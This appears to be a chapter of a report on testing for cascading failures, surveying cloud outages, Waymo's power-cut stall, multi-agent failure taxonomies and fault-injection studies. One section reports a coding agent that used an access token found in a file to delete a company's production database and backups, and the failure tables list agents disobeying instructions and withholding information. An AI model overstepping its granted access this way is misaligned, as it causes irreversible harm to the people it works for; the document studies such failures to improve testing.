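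AWS promised to fix the race, to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to throttle work according to queue length. It also said it was building a test suite for the lease manager's recovery to supplement its existing large-scale tests. Recovery needs its own test because it creates a load that normal operation doesn't. Suppose the refund service receives 100 cases an hour and can process 120. An hour's outage of the model service leaves 100 cases waiting. The refund service can reduce that backlog by only 20 cases an hour, so clearing it takes five hours, and at first a new case waits 50 minutes. If the intake agent reopens any case that has waited 30 minutes, the work doubles to 200 cases an hour and the backlog grows.

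An expert interviewed for the University of New Hampshire's *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* believed that AWS already had a dedicated team working on metastable failures.

### OpenAI's small test cluster

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the video service Sora and OpenAI's API failed for up to four hours and 22 minutes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the cause was a new monitoring service that the company had installed to improve reliability.

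OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines, using software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work for users, and a control plane, which administers the cluster. A monitoring service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request was proportional to the number of machines, the total load grew with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines would then put 10,000 times as much load on its control plane as a cluster of 50.

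OpenAI had tried the new service in a staging cluster, a separate copy of the system for testing, and seen nothing wrong because the problem affected only clusters above a certain size. The company had also checked how much processor time and memory the service used, but not the load it placed on the control plane, which everything else shared.

Stored addresses also hid the fault at first. Machines needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but each kept copies of recent answers, which expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout continued while those copies still worked. Even a test on a full-sized cluster could have passed if it had ended before the copies expired.

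Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, the same minute that customers first noticed problems. But they needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service that had overwhelmed it. They shrank clusters, blocked requests and added capacity until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm. OpenAI promised an emergency way to access the control plane and two kinds of fault-injection test. One would cut off the control plane to see how long the data plane could keep working. The other would deliberately release bad changes to check that the company's systems detect and undo them.

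The same sort of growth could go unnoticed in the refund service. If the intake agent compares each open case with all the others to find duplicates, ten test cases need 45 comparisons, but 1,000 need 499,500. A test therefore needs a realistic number of open cases. It should also include an attempt to switch the agents off while the model service is overloaded.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produces a new file of the characteristics, or features, that the model uses for scoring, and Cloudflare sends the file to its entire network.

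On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed some database permissions, and the query that generated a model's feature file began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handled traffic had a limit of 200 so that it could reserve memory in advance. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed. Every part had behaved reasonably on the inputs its developers expected. Cloudflare (2025) concluded that it should check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users. For the refund service, that means testing the agents with refund policies that are empty, twice the usual length, or full of repeated clauses.

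Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one when both failed. The new version crashed and returned errors to visitors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. A tester who counted only error messages would have missed the old version's failure.

The network also failed, recovered and failed again, because Cloudflare was updating its database machines gradually. The query ran every five minutes, and at first it could produce a good file or a bad one, depending on which machine handled it. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble started. A backlog of logins and retries then slowed the customer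 dashboard until about 15:30. In testing, a fault that vanishes on the second run may mean that the system is only partly updated.

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, later described an investor's program that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

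At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the large seller had not finished. The regulators thought the pause had eased the pressure to sell and given buyers time to return. If so, it stopped the loop without removing its trigger. But nobody can test whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

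The pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, and some traded at a cent. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a broader rule that the SEC approved in June. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

A test of a pause should check how the fault affects connected components that keep running. If a shop paused its payment tool after a run of suspicious refunds, its decision agent could keep approving refunds, and all the payments would go out when the pause ended.

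### A survey of metastable failures

A single outage can't show which mechanisms are common. For their 2022 survey, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public post-mortems and found 21 metastable failures. They added a case from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations.

About 45% of the public cases began with engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change, or with unnoticed bugs. Sudden increases in load contributed to about 35%. In 45% there was more than one trigger, so a test programme that injects only one fault at a time would miss many combinations that cause real outages. Retries kept the failure going in 11 of the 21 cases. The most common remedy was to reduce the load, but engineers often had little idea how far to reduce it.

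The survey gives durations for 18 of the public cases. They range from about ten minutes to just over three days, with a median of 5.6 hours. Seven lasted between four and ten hours.

The Twitter case is the most informative for testers because a test caused it. Engineers ran a peak-load test on a core service on a busy day. As the queue grew, the software spent more time on garbage collection (clearing memory it no longer needed). This created a feedback loop by slowing the work and lengthening the queue further. Engineers cut the load three times, but the service stayed below its target until they restarted it.

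The 21 cases make up about 3.5% of the reports searched, but that figure doesn't measure how common metastable failures are. Many reports lacked the detail needed to tell whether a feedback loop was present, and Huang and colleagues marked several of their cases as only plausible. Another case, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, recovered by itself when the trigger was removed, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of a metastable failure. The share was higher among the largest outages. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable.

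Huang and colleagues may also have missed some kinds of metastable failure because they looked for signs of overload, such as growing queues and retries. They might not have identified a case like the gaming platform's this way. They also could not have found that case by searching public reports, because it came from a company's internal post-mortem.

### What post-mortems leave out

Companies publish only a small selection of their failures. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets certain other conditions, and its page lists 18 summaries since 2011. According to Howard, the company formally reviews every event internally, whatever its size. The unpublished reviews probably cover many cascades that stopped early, which would be especially useful to anyone designing containment.

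The affected company also writes the account of the outage. AWS's summary attributed the race to "unusually high delays" in one updater. After talking to customers, Howard called that wording far too ambiguous. The updater had failed several times in a row to get its turn, and had waited before each new attempt. Howard also described three problems that the summary omits. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but it was lost among hundreds of others. Many of the repair tools relied on the updaters, which had failed. The address records had long machine-generated names, which slowed tired engineers in the middle of the night. A tester could use these lessons, for example, by having real operators rehearse a recovery without their usual tools.

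Readers can't always check the details in companies' outage reports. Cloudflare wrote that its feature file had doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, well under the limit of 200. It also wrote that the number of rows had "more than" doubled, but never gave the final count. An outage's reported duration also depends on a judgement about when it ended. AWS dated the end of its outage to 2:20 pm on 20 October, but its operators were still restoring some customers' data warehouses at 4:05 the next morning.

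Hindsight makes a cause look more obvious than it was. A reader of the AWS summary already knows which of the hundreds of alarms mattered. Calling one defect the "root cause" can also draw attention away from the rest of the failure. AWS called the race between the updaters the root cause, but fixing it would not stop the lease manager from collapsing after another interruption. Howard complained that the least useful reviews end with two tasks, fixing the bug and adding a test for it. The same bug rarely returns, so a test for a whole class of failure, such as recovery with a full backlog, is more useful.

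Even excellent records may not settle what caused a failure. The flash crash left an audit trail of the trading, but the exchange rejected the emphasis on the 75,000-contract sale, noting that it made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the audit trail, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. It instead emphasised a brief, large imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. These accounts overlap, since a large sale can create an imbalance and fast traders can speed up its effects, but they suggest different tests, one varying how a program sells and another varying how many buyers are present.

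Post-mortems also leave out cascades that never happened. Customers don't see the repair that prevents an outage, as Howard noted. Retries sustained about half of the failures in the 2022 survey, but that doesn't show how often retries are dangerous, because nobody reports the huge numbers of ordinary requests they rescue every day. Quiet periods also go unreported. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the consultant Roman Siewko put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year that included the outage and 99.95% over five years. A team that plans its tests from famous outages alone may neglect smaller faults that do more damage in total.

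The most serious gap for AI deployments is silent failures. A company investigates an outage because customers complain or alarms go off. The refund for the coat set off no alarm and the customer had no reason to complain, so there would be no post-mortem.

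## Incidents and failure records from AI systems

Records of AI system failures are either accounts of single incidents or collections of many recorded runs or programs in which researchers have classified what went wrong. The incident accounts resemble cloud companies' post-mortems but usually have less technical detail. The collections can include silent failures, because the researchers check the results even when no alarm went off.

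### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

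The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but many requested confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers, some of them in intersections, worsened the existing traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

The best public figures are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that combines city records with numbers from Waymo. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area affected by a power cut, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, leaving up to 64 where someone had to fetch it. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to the substation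 fire that had caused the power cut.

The queue on Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services also failed. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. They were also receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. Suspending the service did not solve the problem quickly, since reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm.

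The failure depended on how many cars requested confirmation from remote workers at once, so a test of one car would have passed. The car would have driven up to a dark traffic signal and asked for confirmation, an idle remote worker would have answered, and the car would have crossed. Repeating the test at a thousand signals, one after another, would have given the same result.

Some invented numbers illustrate how suddenly this can change as a fleet grows. Suppose the remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute, and during a power cut each moving car asks for help every 40 minutes on average. With 400 cars, requests arrive at 400 / 40 = 10 a minute, and the workers can just keep up. With 800 cars, they arrive at 20 a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when the number of waiting cars, N, satisfies

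(800 − N) / 40 = 10.

That gives N = 400, so half the fleet is stopped, and each request takes 400 / 10 = 40 minutes to answer. If the stopped cars get in the way of the others, and each moving car then needs help every 20 minutes, the same calculation gives 600 cars waiting an hour each.

Some of the cars blocked each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed out that freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that poor handling of the queue could have made delays compound beyond what the shortage of workers would explain. That would be a feedback loop, but the public evidence can't show whether the failure was metastable, because Waymo withdrew its cars while power was still out in parts of the city.

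Other critics focused on planning. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophes. Both thought operators should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. There had also been a smaller warning. SFMTA said that on one afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

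Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and continue training emergency workers. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and said it had set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The company would not disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, which an outsider would need to redo the calculation above with real numbers.

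The first of those changes shortens the queue by reducing confirmation requests, but it also removes some of the independent checks on the car's judgement that served as containment. A test of the new arrangement would have to measure both effects while a whole fleet sends requests at once. The 7,000 crossings are little help here, since a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed safely presumably counts as a success.

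### A deleted database and unplanned connections

Waymo's engineers knew that their cars shared a pool of remote workers, but in other incidents, developers did not know that two parts of a system were connected.

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a production database and all the backups stored with it. The database belonged to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, and the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* that the deletion took a single request to Railway, the company hosting the database.

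The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file. PocketOS had created it for routine work on web addresses and did not know the token could also delete stored data. Railway kept each volume's backups inside the volume, so one deletion removed the data and its backups. Crane blamed Railway for allowing the deletion without asking for confirmation.

Railway recovered the data and now waits 48 hours before making any deletion permanent, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions through Railway's dashboard already had this delay, but the agent had used the API, which did not. A tester who deleted a database through the dashboard could have restored it, and might have concluded that any deletion could be undone. The refund service could have the same gap if the $200 limit applied on the staff website but not to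 requests that agents send straight to the payment tool.

Agents meant to work independently can also become connected. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 that it intended to work independently, but about 1,200 became connected through a shared service. Isolation therefore needs its own test. In the refund service, a tester could put a harmless made-up phrase into one customer's case and then search every other case for it.

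### Amazon's disputed outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages within about a week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Another outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their accounts.

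*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dispute over the cause of the outages. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document that Amazon prepared for a meeting about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back several months. The second no longer included that reference. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, had told staff that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. A forum post, *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, quotes Business Insider as saying that an internal review named the company's AI tool Q as one of the main contributors to the 2 March outage.

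Amazon disputes much of this. It says none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon's statement doesn't identify the outage. Roytburg quotes an earlier wording that attributed the advice to an "agent" instead of an "AI tool".

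Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI involvement. If a person asks an AI tool for advice and then makes a change by hand, one reviewer could call it an AI-assisted change and another could say that no AI-written code was involved. The accounts of approvals may also be compatible, since The Safety Mag describes extra approvals for engineers working on critical systems, while Amazon denies adding them for engineers who use AI tools.

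But even Amazon's version describes a cascade in which AI played a part. The AI tool gave wrong advice because of an outdated wiki page, the engineer acted on the advice, and nothing limited the damage. If either better advice or a tighter limit would have prevented the outage, the wrong advice and the lack of a tighter limit were both causes. The chain resembles the coat refund, in which a doubtful date became a confident summary, except that here a person was in the chain and didn't catch the error. A tester could reproduce it by putting an outdated page into a copy of the wiki, asking the tool for advice, and checking whether the advice mentions the page's age and how far the resulting change spreads before something stops it.

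A similar argument followed an outage at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make changes, and Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", according to Fortune (2026).

### Sorting 1,642 recorded runs

Researchers who run the agents themselves can keep a complete trace, a record of every message and action in a run. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. They developed their failure categories by reading traces, without a preset list. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below come from Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

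| Group | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
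| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, so 15.7% is the share of recorded failures that involved a repeated step, not the share of runs. The mix of failures was fairly stable as the collection grew. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes shares of 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups from an earlier version with just over 200 traces.

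The list is useful for planning tests because each mode gives testers something to look for, but applying it takes judgement. In the coat refund, the records-search agent didn't ask about an ambiguous date and left the original text out of its summary, and the checking agent ran too narrow a check. That one wrong refund could count under three modes, two in one group and the third in another.

Cemri and colleagues measured how consistently people applied the labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The human experts reached 0.88, but on only 15 traces. A language model labelled most of the others, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. Meiklejohn gives the model's accuracy as 94%, which sounds much better. The formula for kappa reconciles the two:

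kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 imply chance agreement of about 74%. This is probably so high because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a labeller who nearly always answered "absent" would often be right.

The study's most quoted result is that agent teams fail 41% to 87% of the time. The range comes from open-source frameworks attempting benchmark tasks, although Meiklejohn calls them "the production frameworks". Different frameworks were tested on different benchmarks, so part of the spread reflects how hard each benchmark was. The range is no guide to how often a working refund service would fail, because researchers choose benchmark tasks to be difficult, whereas most refund requests are routine. Models have also improved a great deal since the study, which dates from March 2025.

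The mix of failures may not carry over to other kinds of deployment either. The agents in a MAST trace share a workspace and one coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people or companies and keep their own private information. Three MAST modes don't arise there: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, and repeating a step, which is the most common mode in the table. Other failures appear only when agents have separate owners. If the shop's agents had to negotiate with a courier company's agent over a lost parcel, the shop's developers would need a different list of failure modes.

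### Finding the agent and step at fault

A label such as "incorrect verification" describes a failure without identifying its cause. Cemri and colleagues came closer to testing a cause by changing a system and rerunning it. Meiklejohn reports a 15.6% improvement from adding a check on whether the team had met its overall objective. Testing every suspected cause in every failed run this way would take a lot of time, so researchers have tried to identify causes from the trace alone.

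Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked people to mark the agent and step responsible for failures in 127 agent systems, then tested whether language models could identify them. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Newer models may do better, but a team that relied on these methods would often repair the wrong component.

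The task is hard partly because a failure can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under that rule, the records-search agent is to blame for the coat refund, because reading the date correctly would have led to a refusal. But giving the checking agent the original record could also have stopped the refund, and it could catch other misreadings that nobody has seen yet. An engineer might reasonably fix the checking agent first, even if it isn't to blame under the rule.

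Failures are easier to attribute when testers know the cause in advance. When Yu and colleagues deliberately disabled one agent, their method identified it 77% of the time. Knowing the cause is one of the main attractions of laboratory fault injection, since observers of an ordinary failed run don't have that information.

### Scanning code for agents that never stop

Some faults can be found in a program before anyone runs it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for loops in which an agent could go on calling models or tools indefinitely. Agents normally work in a loop of acting, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. Popular frameworks offer limits on the number of rounds, but developers can leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place.

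The scanner, IAL-Scan, reads code without executing it:

1. It translates each program into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This step uses knowledge of eight frameworks, because a framework can pass control from one agent to another without any loop appearing in the developer's own code.
2. It joins these elements into a graph and finds the cycles, which are paths that can lead back to where they started.
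3. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly run agents, make costly calls or add to stored text. It drops harmless ones, such as a loop that reads a long list page by page.
4. It checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's own output doesn't count.
5. A language model reviews the remaining cases and can reject them but not add new ones.

Hou and colleagues ran it on 6,549 public projects containing 33 million lines of Python. It found 340 candidates, and the language model's review reduced these to 74. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. The table lists the patterns they found and illustrates each with an invented example from the refund service.

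| Pattern | Cases | How it could happen in the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | The intake agent's output has the wrong format, so the program keeps asking for it again |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | The records-search agent keeps searching for an order that doesn't exist |
| Conversations without a turn limit | 14 | The decision and checking agents keep asking each other for reasons |
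| Workflows without an effective limit | 9 | A case keeps going back from the decision agent to the records-search agent |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | An automatic reply opens a new case, which produces another automatic reply |
| Delegation or evaluation loops | 5 | The checking agent keeps returning the decision for improvement |

None of the 68 loops had a firm limit that covered it, although other causes often contributed. In 28 cases, a tool's results could keep the retries going, and in 26, the model's output determined when to stop. One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. A component test with a model that answers normally would never reach that code.

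A limit can also fail to stop a loop. Suppose the checking agent may take at most ten turns, but the service restarts it whenever it disagrees with the decision agent. Each check ends within its limit, but the service can repeat the check forever. Since all the refund agents use one model service, a single endless case would reduce the capacity available to every other customer. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large bills or tie up a model service in this way.

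Hou and colleagues call all 68 cases failures, but most engineers would call them faults, because the researchers confirmed them by reading the code, not by watching a loop run away. A separate catalogue of 63 documented production incidents, mentioned in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, includes runaway loops and unlimited retries, so such loops do run away in practice. Neither collection gives a failure rate. The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the scanner may have missed others, and nobody knows how often users trigger the loops it found. The catalogue doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble.

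A general-purpose coding agent, given the same job, found 50 of the 68 cases but raised many more false alarms than IAL-Scan. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because it had already found all 68 cases. Still, the result suggests that a team without a specialised scanner could benefit from asking a coding agent to look for unlimited loops and then checking each report by hand.

Hou and colleagues deliberately left out loops that are not visible in source code. The refund service's loop through the payment tool's note is one such loop, because every program in it finishes normally and part of it is a customer deciding to write again.

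## Fault injection in multi-agent systems

Xie and colleagues injected a false notice into teams of agents. Other researchers have tested lost messages, missing evidence, impossible plans and agents that stop working.

### How testers inject a fault

A tester can change four kinds of text in a group of agents: the prompt that gives an agent its instructions, the reply from the language model, a message between agents, and the result from a tool. An interceptor, a small program between sender and receiver, makes the change without altering the agents' own code. In the refund service, it could sit between the records-search agent and the decision agent and turn "ordered 47 days ago" into "ordered 17 days ago".

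A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose the fault and the injection point.
2. Run the task with the interceptor in place but changing nothing.
3. Run it again under the same settings with the fault.
4. Confirm that the changed text reached the receiver.
5. Compare these matched runs, including the steps along the way.

A clean run, with no fault injected, is necessary because agents also fail on their own. Suppose the refund service gets 90 of 100 test cases right in clean runs, but only 63 of those 90 right with the fault. The fault then made the service fail 27 of 90 cases, or 30%. The ten cases it got wrong in clean runs can't be used to measure the fault's effect.

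The fourth step matters because some injected faults never reach their target. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulted runs for their main experiment but excluded 318 that didn't receive the fault. They also disturbed the network in 3,600 separate runs, and in 36% of those the agents' messages showed none of the symptoms the researchers were tracking. Corrupting data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, presumably because the network's own checks caught the damage. Testers therefore have to change the message text directly to learn how an agent handles wrong text.

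Comparing a faulty run with a clean one is hard because language models can behave differently each time. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov et al., 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records each run as a nested series of timed steps. It injects faults at the same points it records, and it labels the affected step so that a tester can line up the two runs. It doesn't yet compare them automatically.

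In tests on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the whole run by 48.1 seconds on average, and delaying one message by a second lengthened it by 59.2 seconds. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled up the averages. A one-second pause doesn't change the words of any message, so much of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two sets of runs without injected faults would show how much.

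### Lost, late and altered messages

Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs in all. Their 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repair and office work. They used three language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and injected faults into three kinds of message:

- A request tells an agent what to do.
- An observation brings back a result from a website or tool.
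- An evidence handoff passes what a worker agent found to an agent that checks it or decides.

The main experiment had six types of fault. One was a lost request, and in the other five the evidence handoff was lost, late, out of date, altered or partly missing. Of the 15,882 faults that arrived, 89.4% had a recorded effect on the system's later behaviour, and 80.2% ended in task failure. In 1,457 runs, the task succeeded despite a recorded effect.

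The damage depended on whether the system could get the lost information again. In the website administration tasks, the agents read pages in a loop, so a later page could replace a lost observation. Of 110 DeepSeek runs that lost an observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the same tasks lost the evidence handoff instead, the agents had already finished reading, and all 110 runs failed.

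The most harmful fault also changed with the task. In one tested layout, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Partly missing evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all the software repairs to fail. A team therefore can't assume that a fault that was harmless in someone else's system will be harmless in its own.

These failure rates probably overstate how often a user would get a wrong answer. In some tasks, a run counted as successful only if the expected evidence supported the result. One Reddit run gave the right answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing. A shop might also want to count an unsupported refund as a failure, but should record it separately from a wrong refund.

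### Silent failures

Zhou and colleagues called a failure silent if nothing rejected the faulty message or stopped the run at the time. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records (about two-thirds of all failures), 1,722, or 20.7%, were silent. The rate varied greatly by fault.

| Fault | Share of recorded failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence partly missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
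| Evidence out of date | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or late | 0% |

A timeout can detect a lost message because the next agent is left waiting. But if the message is readable and incomplete, the agent can still act on it, so the run continues. Invalid data got past the support website's safeguard in the same way during the October 2025 AWS outage.

*AgentCheck* (2026) shows the same pattern for tool results. It gave five agent configurations ten tests for each type of fault. The agents passed between 8.6 and 10 tests on average when the fault was in running the tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it was in the quality of the data. Testers who inject only timeouts and error messages are therefore using the faults that agents handle best.

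Silent failures also occur without fault injection. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 of them in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, or about 17%. The agents were writing software, and code that passed its tests could still be insecure. The tasks came from security-focused collections, so the rate for ordinary programming could be quite different.

### Why the flat layout did better

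Zhou and colleagues compared three topologies. In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to a decision agent. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker and receives the evidence back. The flat topology adds a direct branch from the worker to the decision agent to the sequential path.

With faults injected, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential layout in 3.3% and the hierarchical layout in 3.2%. Most of the difference is due to the flat layout's direct branch, which carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others' when the evidence handoff was lost, and about 42 points higher when the evidence was altered. The difference was less than one point when the fault affected a request or an observation,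 because both routes then depended on the same damaged information.

The overall advantage of 50 points depends heavily on the choice of faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff that the branch bypasses. If half the faults had affected requests instead, the advantage would have been about 30 points. The name "flat" is also a little misleading, because the benefit came from a second route, which a hierarchical system could also have.

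In the refund service, sending the records-search agent's summary by two routes would protect against a lost message but not a date the agent misread, because both copies would contain the same mistake.

The second route did little to reduce silent failures. In one matched comparison, 94.6% of sequential runs failed, compared with 32.1% of flat runs. But silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs, so they made up more than half of all failures in the flat layout. An operator who counted only the failures that raised an alarm would think the flat layout had cut failures by about 80%, when the actual reduction was about 66%.

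Changing the layout helped much more than changing the model. In a comparison of 1,408 faulted cases across every combination of model and layout, switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes rescued mostly different cases. The flat layout probably helped more because it supplied evidence that even a better model can't use if it never receives it. But none of the three models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might notice the missing evidence and look it up again if the system gave it a way to.

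### When protections worked

Zhou and colleagues also tested two protections in 1,098 runs. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task needs and fetches the evidence again if it doesn't. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, only resending rescued 72, and only the evidence check rescued the other 34.

If a payment instruction gets lost, a refund service should resend it with the same case number, so that the payment tool can recognise a duplicate and pay only once. If a summary has no order date, resending it won't help, and the service has to look up the order again.

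The evidence check worked only when the system could still reach good evidence. The researchers tested this by spreading the same fault to more routes, with 18 runs for each combination.

| Where the fault occurred | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 of 18 succeeded | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and later attempts to recover | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
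| Every route for evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A retry through the same faulty component can therefore give a false sense of security. If the records-search agent misreads day-first dates, it will probably misread them again on a retry. The check also depends, like Xie and colleagues' filter, on someone having specified what counts as good evidence.

In one of these tests, every run with an injected fault in the flat layout succeeded even without protection, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A tester who checked only the final answers would have missed these errors, which could have caused failures after the next change to the layout.

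*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) combines output checking with agent replacement. A supervising program attached to each agent has other agents' outputs checked against the needs of their roles and requests a new attempt if an output falls short. If an agent keeps failing or doesn't answer in time, another component replaces it with a new agent in the same role. The researchers stopped agents at random and scrambled the words in prompts and outputs, then removed parts of the protection to see what each contributed. The table gives success rates on web development tasks.

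| Version | No faults | All three faults |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 59.7% | 49.8% |
| Without peer checks | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Without replacement | 52.5% | 4.1% |
| Without either | 46.1% | 0% |

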